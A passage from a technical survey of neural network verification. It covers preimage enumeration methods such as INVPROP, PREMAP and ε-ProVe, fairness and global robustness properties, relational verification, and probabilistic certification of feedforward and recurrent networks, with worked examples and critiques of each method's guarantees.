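In the running example, the box with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from 0.75 to 1 contains the whole violation set, so its coverage is 100%, but a quarter of the box is compliant, so its error is 25%. The smaller square where both inputs lie between 0.75 and 1 has no error but covers only two thirds of the violation set. The larger box is better for blocking dangerous inputs, since its error only causes some needless interventions, while the smaller square is better for producing training examples that must all be violations.

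*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) defines a relaxed version of the problem. The program must return regions that, with confidence 1 − δ, have a coverage of at least c and an error of at most ε.

### The cost of a slanted boundary

Boxes are easy to read, store and sample from, but they fit slanted boundaries poorly. The table shows how much of the running example's violation set can be covered without error by separate boxes with a minimum side length.

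| Minimum side | Boxes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 5/6 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 11/12 |

The single box in the first row is the square in the corner. The rest of the violation set is a triangle to its left, bounded by the line x1 + x2 = 1.5. Boxes can only fill the triangle in steps, so halving the uncovered part takes twice as many boxes, and 99% coverage takes 34. With five inputs, halving the uncovered part can take about 16 times as many boxes, for the same reason that exact counting slows down.

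Regions with slanted sides avoid this problem. Together, the conditions x1 + x2 > 1.5 and x2 > 0.75 describe the violation set exactly.

### Regions that are certain

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) find such conditions with a method called INVPROP, described in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*. It returns a region guaranteed to contain the whole preimage, so no input outside it can produce the outputs in question.

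Suppose we want a lower limit on x2 for violating inputs in the running example. The output N is negative at every violating input, so x2 is greater than x2 + γ·N there for any positive γ. We can bound this sum on a whole region in the same way as an ordinary output.

1. On the full square, the lowest value of x2 + N is 0.5, so every violating input has x2 above 0.5.
2. On the upper half of the square, which must contain all the violations, the lowest value of x2 + 0.5·N is 0.75, so every violating input has x2 above 0.75.

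The second limit is the true edge of the violation set. Repeating the procedure for x1 + x2 eventually gives the other edge, 1.5. In a larger network, bound propagation replaces these exact minima with looser lower bounds. INVPROP also tightens, in each round, the limits on the values inside the network.

Kotha and colleagues applied INVPROP to a small network that steers a moving object, to find all the states from which the object would hit an obstacle ten steps later. The region they found was 1.46 times as large as the true set and took 18 seconds to compute. An earlier method returned a region about 4,000 times as large as the true set and took 43 seconds.

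An intersection of such conditions is always convex, with no dents or gaps, but many preimages are not convex. On a network trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs, 40 conditions gave a region 4.39 times too large. Splitting the input square into four and treating each quarter separately reduced this to 1.14. Splitting becomes impractical with many inputs, where Kotha and colleagues expect their method to work best with plain boxes. The work of tightening every layer also grows with the square of the number of layers.

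PREMAP, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, can also return regions that lie entirely inside the preimage. Bound propagation gives a linear formula that is never below the network's output, and wherever this formula is negative, the output must be negative too. On the full square of the running example, the formula is

N(x1, x2) ≤ 2 − 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2

This formula is not negative anywhere in the square, so it confirms no violations. PREMAP then splits the problem, either on an input or on a neuron. Splitting on the second ReLU separates the inputs with x1 ≤ x2 from the rest. For x1 ≤ x2 the formula becomes 1.5 − x1 − x2, and for the rest it becomes 1.5 − 2·x2. These formulas are negative on exactly the two triangles that make up the violation set, so a single split gives 100% coverage with no error.

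PREMAP uses random samples to decide which part to split next and to estimate its coverage, so the stated coverage is uncertain. The regions are certain to be valid, no matter when the user stops the program.

Larger networks need many more splits. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) present PREMAP2, a faster version that chooses neurons better and draws new samples when a part has too few. They tested it on traffic-sign classifiers by allowing any change to a small patch of the image, between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, and looking for the changes that keep the label the same. The table shows how often each program covered 90% of these changes within ten minutes. ProbSpec, the branch-and-bound program by Boetius and colleagues, splits only on inputs.

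| Network | ProbSpec | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 29% | 50% | 85% |
| Convolutional | 13% | 36% | 70% |

The problem can be hard even when the network has few inputs. On a controller for an aircraft rejoining a formation, PREMAP2 had covered 46.5% of the preimage after ten minutes, and PREMAP had covered none. Björklund and colleagues made both programs split on neurons, however, even where splitting on inputs might have worked better. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, ran PREMAP2 on a two-input network whose preimage is curved and in several pieces. Coverage reached 80% after about two minutes, and doubling the computation did not raise it.

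Hess and Feuerriegel propose designing the network so that its preimages are easy to compute. Their network, TRIO, measures the input's distance to a number of learned centres, turns each distance into a score that rises with distance, and outputs the lowest score. The output is then below a limit exactly when the input lies within some radius of at least one centre. Since TRIO can stretch each distance measure in different directions, the preimage is a union of ellipsoids. Computing it took 0.01 seconds. The preimage is exact for TRIO, but TRIO only approximates the function it was trained on. An engineer can't use this method to check an existing network of another design.

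### ε-ProVe: testing boxes by sampling

Marzari and colleagues' program ε-ProVe gives up certainty for speed. The ε in its name is the minimum width of a box, not the tolerated fraction. The program starts with the whole input region as one box:

1. Draw n random inputs from the box and calculate the margin of each.
2. If no margin is negative, accept the box as compliant.
3. If every margin is negative, record the box as violating.
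4. Otherwise, split the box in two and return to step 1 for each half, with fresh samples.
5. Leave out any box that is still mixed at the minimum size.

Step 2 is the zero-failure test, based on Wilks's tolerance limits and applied to one box at a time. The sample size has to allow for the number of tests. Marzari and colleagues use

n ≥ ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / ln(1 − ε)

where m is the number of boxes returned as compliant or as violating, whichever is larger, and ε is again the tolerated fraction. For 10,000 boxes, a tolerated fraction of 0.5% and 99.9% confidence, this gives 3,216 samples per box. They use 3,500.

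But m should include every box tested, since a box that failed and was split could also have passed by luck. If the program ends with L boxes, including the mixed boxes left out in step 5, it has tested 2L − 1, because each split adds two tests and one box to L.

The correction requires few extra samples. Doubling m from 10,000 to 20,000 adds about 138 samples per box, bringing the total to 3,354, which is still below the 3,500 used. To be safe whatever the search does, an engineer can set m to the largest possible number of tests. Marzari and colleagues allow at most 18 splits in a row, so the program can test at most 524,287 boxes, and 4,006 samples per box would be enough.

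The next table shows some of their results. The reference figures come from an exact count for the random network and from one million random samples for the others.

| Network | Inputs | Compliant boxes | Share of inputs in them | Compliant share, reference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network 2_20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
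| Aircraft 2.1, property 2 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| Aircraft 3.3, property 2 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |

For aircraft network 2.1, the boxes contain 98% of the compliant inputs. But if a backup system took over for every input outside the boxes, at least 70% of its interventions would be unnecessary, assuming inputs are spread evenly over the region. This is because 2.53% of all inputs lie outside the boxes, while only 0.75% are violations.

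The tolerance is also large compared with the violation rate. Each accepted box may contain up to 0.5% violations, so violations inside the boxes may make up as much as 0.49% of all inputs. The guarantee therefore allows about two thirds of this network's violations to lie in regions labelled compliant. The real share is probably much lower. Marzari and colleagues used an exact counter to check all 252 boxes for another random network and found violations in only two, at rates of 0.03% and 0.05%.

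ε-ProVe can miss small pockets of violations. If violations make up 0.01% of the inputs, 3,500 samples from the whole region will miss them about 70% of the time, and ε-ProVe will then accept the entire region as one compliant box. Accepting the whole region was correct for aircraft network 3.3, since the property holds there.

ε-ProVe's guarantee on coverage is weaker than its guarantee on error. The theorem assumes that the true set can be divided exactly into boxes at least k times as wide as the minimum. No finite number of boxes can do this for a set with a slanted edge, including the violation set of the running example. The theorem can still be applied to the part that boxes do fill, but even then it guarantees only a fraction ((k − 2)/k)^d of that part, where d is the number of inputs. With five inputs and k = 10, that is about 33%. The measured coverage in the table is much better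 evidence than this.

The choice of splits strongly affects the result, and the program works best when it cuts where the samples separate compliant inputs from violating ones. On aircraft network 2.1, splitting along a randomly chosen input instead produced between 22,853 and 31,515 boxes and took four to five minutes.

### RF-ProVe: proposing boxes with a random forest

A single sequence of splits can break a simple region into many pieces, because a cut that helps in one place also cuts through regions elsewhere. RF-ProVe, the program that Marzari, Bicego and colleagues introduced, tries many different sequences and keeps the best boxes. It uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each train on a slightly different sample of the data:

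1. Draw 20,000 random inputs and run the network on them.
2. Train decision trees to predict which inputs produce the target outputs. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, called leaves, with at most five cuts between the whole space and any leaf.
3. Collect the leaves in which every training input produces a target output.
4. Accept a leaf at once if it contains at least n training inputs. Otherwise, draw n fresh inputs from it and accept it only if all of them produce a target output.
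5. Remove duplicates, estimate the coverage from other random inputs, and go on to the next tree until the coverage is high enough.

Boxes from different trees in RF-ProVe may overlap, whereas the probabilistic hulls of Li and colleagues meet only at their faces, so the hulls' probabilities can be added.

The table compares RF-ProVe with PREMAP and ε-ProVe. Each cell gives the number of regions, the coverage and the time. VCAS is another aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the other tasks are balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and rejoining a formation.

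| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 122, 90.5%, 0.65 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Cart pole | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 72, 76.5%, 2 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 440, 76.5%, 12 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Formation | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

RF-ProVe needed the fewest regions on three tasks and tied with PREMAP on VCAS. Only RF-ProVe reached the 90% target on the formation task, where ε-ProVe ran into memory problems, but ε-ProVe was faster on two of the four tasks. PREMAP's regions contain no errors, while RF-ProVe's measured error was between 0.06% and 0.3%, below the tolerance of 0.5%. The comparison uses the original PREMAP, not the faster PREMAP2.

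The fresh samples in step 4 are essential. When Marzari and colleagues accepted every leaf that looked pure in training, the error rose to about 3.5% on the lunar lander and formation tasks. Many of those leaves contained too few training inputs to reveal the exceptions.

Step 4 also skips the fresh test for any leaf that has enough training inputs. This breaks the independence that the zero-failure test requires, because the training algorithm chose the tree's cuts to keep unwanted inputs out of the leaf.

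Each leaf has at most five cuts, which limits the damage. In the worst case, every cut lies directly against an unwanted training input, so the leaf can extend past the true boundary on five sides. A leaf with 1,379 training inputs would then exceed the 0.5% tolerance about 18% of the time instead of 0.1%. Decision-tree software usually cuts halfway between neighbouring inputs of different classes, which makes this much less likely. Repeated inputs can also cause a problem, because each tree draws its training inputs with replacement, and 1,379 entries typically include only about 870 different inputs. If the program counts repeats, a leaf right at the tolerance passes about 1.3% of the time. Testing every leaf on fresh inputs would solve both problems with little extra work.

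The stated confidence also doesn't account for testing many boxes. RF-ProVe sets n to 1,379, the number of samples needed for a single box, but a forest of 100 trees could propose up to 1,600 boxes. If all of them were just above the tolerance, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 80%. Raising n to 2,850 would bring that chance back to 0.1%.

Overlaps can also raise the error above the tolerance. Suppose two boxes share nearly all of their volume but extend past opposite edges of the true region, so that 0.5% of each box lies outside it. Each box meets the tolerance, but almost 1% of their union lies outside the true region. The proof of the error guarantee doesn't account for this because it adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they did not overlap.

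The experiments used far fewer training inputs than the coverage theorem requires. For the cart-pole task, which has four input variables, the theorem requires more than 1.4 billion training inputs with five cuts per leaf, but only 20,000 were drawn. The coverage figures in the table are therefore estimates from random test inputs. In another experiment with up to 30 input variables, coverage stayed above 75% and the error stayed below the 5% tolerance. But if leaves are limited to five cuts, each can restrict at most five variables, so regions whose shape depends on more variables may be hard to cover.

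### Training on the enumerated regions

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses enumerated regions to train a network V that marks where a controller is safe. The states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the claimed safe region. The claim is correct only if every state in the region obeys the safety rule and the controller never moves the system out of the region. A violating input is a state in the region where either condition fails.

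An earlier method searches for such states with projected gradient descent and retrains V on them. Once the search stops finding any, an exact verifier tries to prove that none remain. If the search missed any, the verifier takes a long time and returns only one counterexample, and the cycle repeats.

Clement and colleagues replace the gradient search with a forest like RF-ProVe's:

1. Enumerate boxes that cover most of the violation set.
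2. Draw states from these boxes and discard any that do not actually violate a condition.
3. Retrain V on the rest, and enumerate again at regular intervals.
4. When no more violations turn up, run the exact verifier.

Coverage matters more than error here. Step 2 checks every state, so errors in the boxes only waste samples, whereas missed regions do more harm. The exact verifier provides the final guarantee, which does not depend on the enumeration's confidence level.

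The next table gives averages over three runs. "Safe states found" is the share of truly safe starting states that the proved region contains.

| Task | State variables | Gradient search: safe states found | Time | Enumeration: safe states found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 s | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Cart pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
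| Model racing car | 4 | no proof in 150 min | – | 61.6% | 1,729 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 69.9% | 1,732 s |

Enumeration was faster on every task, though the gradient search's times varied too much between runs for the exact speedups to be informative. The gradient search produced no proof for the racing car. Of the other tasks, enumeration proved a clearly larger region only for the robot arm, and it proved a slightly smaller one for the cart pole. Clement and colleagues attribute the smaller region to the curved boundary of the cart pole's violation set, which boxes only roughly approximate.

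To test whether the boxes help, they also trained V on violating states drawn at random from the whole state space. On the pendulum, training took an average of 1,934 rounds with random sampling and 1,563 with enumeration. On the robot arm, random sampling had produced no proof after 5,000 rounds, while enumeration needed 2,129.

They then used the racing car's proved region as a safety filter. At each step, the filter predicts the next state and switches to a backup controller if that state would lie outside the region. In five simulated drives with randomly placed obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time and the backup controller alone crashed four times. With the filter, the car never crashed, but it also braked whenever its predicted state left the region, which may explain part of the improvement. The proof applies to a neural network that approximates the car's motion,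 so it is only as reliable as that approximation.

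## Properties that compare inputs, groups or sequences

Each region enumerated so far consists of inputs that break a rule on their own. Many legal and safety rules don't work that way. It takes two applicants to break individual fairness, a whole population to break the four-fifths guideline, and a series of moments to break a rule on following distance. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, write rules about several inputs in the general form

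for all x1, …, xk: if Q(x1, …, xk), then R(N(x1), …, N(xk))

where Q is a precondition on the inputs taken together and R is a postcondition on their outputs. With k = 1, this is the kind of property that verifiers usually check. With k = 2, it covers individual fairness, robustness at all inputs at once, and monotonicity, such as a rule that a higher income must never lower a credit score. These properties are harder to prove, and the strict version of one of them is useless. Researchers therefore relax them, either by exempting some inputs or by tolerating a small share of violations.

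### Why strict global robustness fails

A network is globally robust for a perturbation radius r if no two inputs within r of each other get different decisions:

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r, then decision(x) = decision(x′)

If the inputs vary continuously, only a network that gives every input the same decision can satisfy this property. A straight line from an approved input to a rejected one can be divided into steps no longer than r. The decision must change at some step, and the inputs before and after that step form a counterexample. In the running example, (0.70, 0.79) and (0.71, 0.80) are such a pair for r = 0.01, and shorter steps give closer pairs. The flip test for individual fairness avoids this problem because it changes only the protected attribute, which has no intermediate values.

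One remedy is to limit the change in the output instead of forbidding a change of decision:

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r, then |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ t

In each of the running example's four linear formulas, the absolute values of the weights on x1 and x2 add up to 0 or 2. Under the maximum distance, changing the input by r therefore changes the output by at most 2r, so the property holds for t = 2r. This also gives a local guarantee: an approved input with output y stays approved under any change up to y/2. At (0.6, 0.6), the output is 0.3 and the guaranteed radius is 0.15, which is the exact limit. At (0.2, 0.4), the guaranteed radius is 0.25, but the true limit is 0.45 because the output is flat around that input.

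*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an output that lets the network abstain. The network is globally robust if any two inputs within r of each other get the same answer, unless it abstains on at least one of them. Suppose the running example approves when its output is above 0.05, rejects when it is below −0.05, and otherwise abstains. The outputs of an approved and a rejected input then differ by more than 0.1, so the inputs must be more than 0.05 apart. The network is therefore globally robust for r = 0.05, and it abstains on 3.75% of the square. A network that always abstains would also be globally robust, so training has to reward correct answers as well.

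This approach needs a reliable upper limit on how fast the outputs can change. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier programs could certify answers that were not robust. Such programs often estimate the limit with power iteration, an approximate method that does not guarantee a valid upper limit. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved the program correct.

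### Confidence thresholds

The threshold κ that Athavale and colleagues use for fairness also fixes the definition of global robustness, because it exempts any two nearby inputs if the network's softmax confidence is at most κ on both.

In the running example, we can treat the output y as the score for "approve" and 0 as the score for "reject". The confidence in the decision is then 1/(1 + e^(−|y|)). For r = 0.05, the decision can change only if y is within 0.1 of zero, where the confidence is at most 52.5%. The network is therefore globally robust for κ = 0.525.

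This number depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores by 100 raises the required threshold to about 99.995%, and dividing them by 100 lowers it to 50.03%, though neither changes any decision. Values of κ therefore can't be compared between networks whose scores are scaled differently, and a network can pass at a low κ just because its confidence is always low.

Athavale and colleagues tested networks with up to 50 neurons. On the German credit dataset, they found counterexamples to global robustness at confidence thresholds (κ) below 0.7 and proved robustness at thresholds above 0.75. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, they took 26 seconds to find a pair of defendants who differed in ethnicity and got different decisions even at κ = 0.99. They took 171 minutes to prove that no such pair exists at κ = 0.999. The number of defendants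 this proof protects depends on how often the network is more than 99.9% confident.

They also proved global robustness on Adult and on a law school dataset for all thresholds above 0.5. This result is weaker than it looks. Both tasks have two classes, and the higher of two softmax values is always at least 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 exempts almost no inputs. By the walking argument, a network can pass such a test only if its decision hardly depends on the numerical inputs. The network they verified on Adult was 77% accurate, while always predicting an income of $50,000 or less would be right about 76% of the time.

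The method is also less suitable for networks with many classes. Verifiers can't handle the exponentials in softmax, so Athavale and colleagues approximate softmax with straight-line pieces. With n classes, the approximation error can reach (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², plus a small constant. The fraction is 0 for two classes but 0.5 for ten, which is half the confidence scale. Their printed lower bound on softmax also adds log(n − 1) where it should subtract it, though this makes no difference with two classes.

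Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, apply a confidence threshold, κ, to changes around a single image. Their condition requires the highest score to lead the second-highest by at least −ln(1/κ − 1), because a smaller lead means the confidence is below κ. For κ = 0.8, the required lead is about 1.39. With ten classes, however, that lead guarantees a confidence of only 31%. A proof therefore holds for the 80% threshold, but a reported counterexample may have much lower confidence.

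In one of their examples, a change of up to 16/255 per pixel makes a CIFAR-10 network classify a horse as a deer, with 24% confidence. The network fails ordinary local robustness but passes at the 80% threshold, because every misclassification within that radius has confidence below 80%. A change of the same size to a photograph of a ship left its label unchanged but reduced the confidence from 96% to 22%. If a person reviews every decision below 80% confidence, the first case is harmless, but the second adds to the reviewer's work. Afzal and colleagues add a few layers to the network that compute such conditions, so any existing verifier can check them. They tested this method on 8,870 problems.

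### Running two copies of the network

Like Fairify's solver, an ordinary verifier can check pairs of inputs by working on two copies of the network, joined into one larger network. In the running example, the combined network has four inputs and four ReLUs. The precondition limits how much the two copies' inputs can differ, and an extra layer computes the margin from both outputs.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) extends this idea with two small helper networks. One maps each point in a box to a pair of inputs that meets the precondition, and the other computes the margin. For monotonicity, the first helper takes two incomes and passes the lower one to the first copy and the higher one to the second. ReLUs can do this exactly, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). As printed, the definition also lets all the other inputs differ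 between the copies, so only a network whose output depends on no input except income could satisfy it. To express the intended rule, both copies must receive the same values for those other inputs.

A second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of combinations of active and inactive units, from 2^300 to 2^600 for an aircraft network. Bounding each copy separately also ignores how close together their inputs are. In the running example, outputs on the square range from −0.5 to 1.5, so separate bounds allow a difference of 2 between the copies, although the true maximum difference for r = 0.05 is 0.1.

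A better method bounds the differences themselves. Let d1 and d2 be the differences between the copies' inputs, each between −0.05 and 0.05.

1. The sums inside the first ReLU differ by d1 + d2, and those inside the second by d1 − d2. Both differences lie between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so the values after each ReLU also differ by at most 0.1.
3. The output combines the two ReLUs, so it differs by at most 0.2.

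This bound is ten times tighter than the previous one but still twice the true maximum. Bounding the ReLU differences above and below with straight lines, while keeping d1 and d2 as variables, lowers it to 0.15.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, then split the problem. Ordinary branch and bound splits on whether one ReLU is active. Their program, SABRE, splits on which copy has the larger sum inside a given ReLU. If the first copy's sum is larger by D, its value after the ReLU is larger by something between 0 and D. In the running example, three cases are enough:

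| d1 + d2 | d1 − d2 | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | any | 0.1 |
| 0 or less | 0 or more | 0.1 |
| 0 or less | 0 or less | 0.1 |

All three bounds equal the true maximum, so the proof is as tight as possible.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems that limit how much an output may change between two nearby inputs. Each program first ran RaVeN, an earlier method that bounds differences without splitting, then worked on the problems RaVeN left open. The fourth column gives the better of two versions that split on single ReLUs.

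| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting on single ReLUs | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE solved 204 more problems than RaVeN, which solved 115, but 498 of the 817 remained unsolved. It also did worse than the simpler splits on CIFAR-10. SABRE is incomplete, so it might not solve every problem even with unlimited time. Knowing which copy has the larger sum still leaves a range of possible differences after the ReLU, so SABRE can run out of splits without reaching an answer.

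On the aircraft networks, properties that compare two inputs are much harder to verify. The best verifiers settle all of the competition's aircraft problems, but RaVeN and SABRE together settled only 109 of 230 problems about pairs, even with a longer time limit of 420 seconds. For the image networks, both inputs came from a small box around one image, extending at most 12 brightness levels in each direction, and they could differ from each other by at most 3 levels. Fukuda and colleagues call this global robustness, but a proof covers only images in that box.

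Francobaldi and colleagues build a network that is easy to check, rather than checking a finished one. They force the values in an inner layer to stay between two much simpler functions of the input. The verifier then proves the property from these two functions and a simple output layer, without analysing the complicated part of the network. The proof covers the whole network because the inner values can't leave the permitted range. However, training may restrict the network more than the property requires. They tested the method on monotonicity, on robustness for handwritten digits and on fairness for three datasets.

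### One sample for every threshold

Sampling can handle much larger networks, but testing many combinations of r and κ normally requires a correction for each additional test. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, developed a method at TU Wien that covers every combination with a single sample:

1. Draw inputs independently from a stated distribution.
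2. For each input, record the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different decision. A verifier or an attack supplies the distance.
3. Plot each input as a point, with distance on one axis and confidence on the other.
4. For any r and κ, check whether the sample contains a point with distance below r and confidence of at least κ. If not, issue a certificate.

The counterexamples for each combination of r and κ fill one corner of this plot. A sample is an ε-net if every such corner that contains none of its points has probability below ε. This holds for all corners at once, so the engineer can choose r and κ after looking at the sample.

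The required sample size depends on the flexibility of the regions, measured by their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points for which the regions can pick out every possible subset. Corners can do this for two suitably placed points but never for three, because any corner that contains both the point with the greatest distance and the point with the lowest confidence also contains all the others. Their VC dimension is therefore 2, however many inputs or classes the network has. Small discs placed freely around sampled violations are far more flexible, because enough of them can pick out any subset of any sample.

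For VC dimension d, a sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ 2/(ε·ln 2) · (ln(1/δ) + d·ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8)))

Since s appears on both sides, a computer has to search for the smallest value that works. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025), the thesis behind this work, uses ε = 0.36% and δ = 0.5% in some experiments, which require 21,294 samples. The zero-failure test would need 1,467 for a single combination fixed in advance, so covering all combinations takes about 15 times as many.

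A simpler argument needs fewer samples here. If distance and confidence are each rounded to one of a million values, there are 10^12 combinations. Dividing δ by 10^12 in the zero-failure test gives 9,114 samples, less than half of Blohm's number. The ε-net formula is valid, but its constants are larger than necessary.

Engineers want a bound on the share of confident inputs that are fragile, meaning that the network makes a different decision within r. The 0.36% bound is on the share of all inputs that are both confident and fragile. If only 1% of inputs are confident, a network that is fragile on a third of them still meets it. Blohm and colleagues therefore divide the bound by a lower limit on the share of inputs that are confident, which they prove from the same sample. With a lower limit of 5%, at most 7.2% of the confident inputs are fragile. Each of the two bounds can fail with probability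 0.5%, so the overall confidence is 99%. The guarantee applies only if enough sampled inputs have a confidence of at least κ, which with these settings means that κ may be at most the 19,766th-lowest confidence in the sample.

The method can also predict a radius for a new input from one run of the network. The run gives the network's confidence on that input, and the predicted radius is the smallest distance among sampled inputs with at least that confidence. This radius is a step function of confidence. The chance that the true distance is shorter than predicted is at most ε times the number of steps.

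Blohm tested the method on a digit classifier with about 39,000 parameters and a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 270,000. In 62 of 64 experiments, the results on separate test images stayed within the stated limits. The other two exceeded a limit only slightly, one of them because of five images. In the plots, an adversarially trained digit classifier was much more robust than an ordinary one at high confidence, but less robust at lower confidence.

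A certificate's guarantee depends on how the distances were measured. Bound propagation may underestimate a distance, which is safe. Projected gradient descent may miss the nearest counterexample and overestimate the distance, so the guarantee covers only violations that this attack can find.

The source of the samples also limits the guarantee. With projected gradient descent, Blohm used an ε of about 0.014%, which requires about 670,000 inputs. He generated them by adding random noise to 8,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, an average of about 84 inputs per image. Strictly, the certificate covers only noisy copies of those 8,000 images. The evidence that it extends to new photographs comes from the test images, not the theorem.

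Other sampling methods test random changes to an input instead of searching for the nearest counterexample. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* gives guarantees on the probability that a random input keeps its decision under a random change. *gRoMA* (2023) also measures how often random changes cause errors, and reports the result separately for each output class. In the running example, take the input (0.9, 0.7) and r = 0.1. Blohm and colleagues would count this input as fragile, because a change of just over 0.05 reverses the decision. A uniformly random change within r reverses it only 25% of the time. The two measures differ far more for images, which have thousands of input values.

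### Selection rates with error bars

Group fairness compares two probabilities, and sampling can estimate both. Suppose an engineer draws 10,000 women and 10,000 men from a simulated population of applicants, and the network selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. By Hoeffding's bound, both rates are within 1.73 percentage points of their true values, with 99% confidence. The true ratio of the women's rate to the men's could therefore be as high as 31.73/38.27, or 0.83. The observed ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths, but this bound does not rule out a true ratio above four-fifths.

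With 25,000 applicants per group, the error falls to 1.09 percentage points and the ratio is at most 0.799, so the network fails the guideline. Hoeffding's bound is conservative for rates like these. The usual normal approximation would need only about 6,000 applicants per group, but its confidence level is approximate. On small networks, branch and bound can compute guaranteed bounds on both rates.

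Running a network 50,000 times is easy, so a lack of data need never leave a disparity in its decisions in doubt, as it can when an employer has hired only 14 people. But if the simulation gets the applicants' qualifications wrong, a larger sample makes the estimate of the disparity more precise without correcting that error.

Sun and colleagues' 2021 method learns a Markov chain from the network's behaviour, meaning a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. In the simplest chain for comparing groups, an applicant moves from a starting state to "woman" or "man", and then to "selected" or "rejected". The method estimates the probabilities by running the network on sampled applicants until the error is small enough at the chosen confidence level. It then checks the difference between the groups' probabilities of being selected.

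For this simple chain, the probabilities are just the two selection rates. The chain becomes more useful with further states, such as whether a particular hidden unit is active, because these can help show where a disparity arises. These states must also record the group, because the next step in a Markov chain depends only on the current state. Suppose a hidden unit is active for half of each group. The network selects 20% of women and 30% of men when the unit is active, and 40% of women and 50% of men when it is not. The true selection rates are then 30% for women and 40% for men. If the groups are equally large and the chain merges them into one "active" and one "inactive" state, it gives 35% for both.

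### Networks with a memory

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Two robots with identical networks and the same current sensor readings can therefore act differently if they reached the same place by different routes. To check whether a robot might steer into an obstacle, a verifier has to cover every hidden state the robot could have at that moment.

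Enclosing these states in a box can produce false alarms. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that always add up to zero, as in (1, -1) and (-1, 1). The smallest box around these states also contains (1, 1), which never occurs but may be the only point in the box where the network steers wrongly.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a program called RNN-ProVe. They prove that measuring the violating hidden states exactly is #P-hard, so the program estimates them:

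1. Run the trained network in its environment and record the hidden states that occur.
2. Train a classifier to recognise feasible states, meaning those that the network can actually reach in a given situation.
3. Draw hidden states at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Fix the current sensor reading and count how many of these states lead to the forbidden action.

The estimated volume of feasible violating states must be within ε of the true volume with confidence 1 − δ, where both volumes are shares of all possible hidden states. The total error is at most the sum of the classifier's error, from accepting impossible states or rejecting feasible ones, and the sampling error, from estimating the share with a finite sample. If ε is 2 percentage points and the engineer allows 1 point for each error, Hoeffding's bound requires 26,492 sampled states to keep the sampling error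 within its limit with 99% confidence. If the limit on the classifier's error also comes from a sample, splitting δ evenly between the two estimates raises this number to 29,958.

More samples reduce the sampling error but not the classifier's error, which is harder to measure. Running the network provides plenty of feasible states, so an engineer can estimate how often the classifier wrongly rejects one. But no number of runs can prove that a state never occurs, so there is no equally reliable way to count the impossible states that the classifier accepts.

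Dividing by the volume of the whole hidden-state space weakens the guarantee further. Marzari and Marchesini describe the feasible states as a lower-dimensional set within that space, so their volume is practically zero. Suppose they fill 1% of the space and ε is also 1%. An estimate of zero violations then meets the guarantee even if every feasible state leads to a collision. Dividing by the volume of the feasible states would give a more useful number, but the sampling error would grow accordingly. Neither number is the probability of a collision, because the network may visit some feasible states far more often than others.

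For teams of robots, the reported figure is the highest violation volume of any single robot. This can understate how often the team fails, because the team fails if even one robot breaks its rule. For example, if each of five robots independently breaks its rule in 10% of cases, at least one does so in 41% of cases.

### Language models

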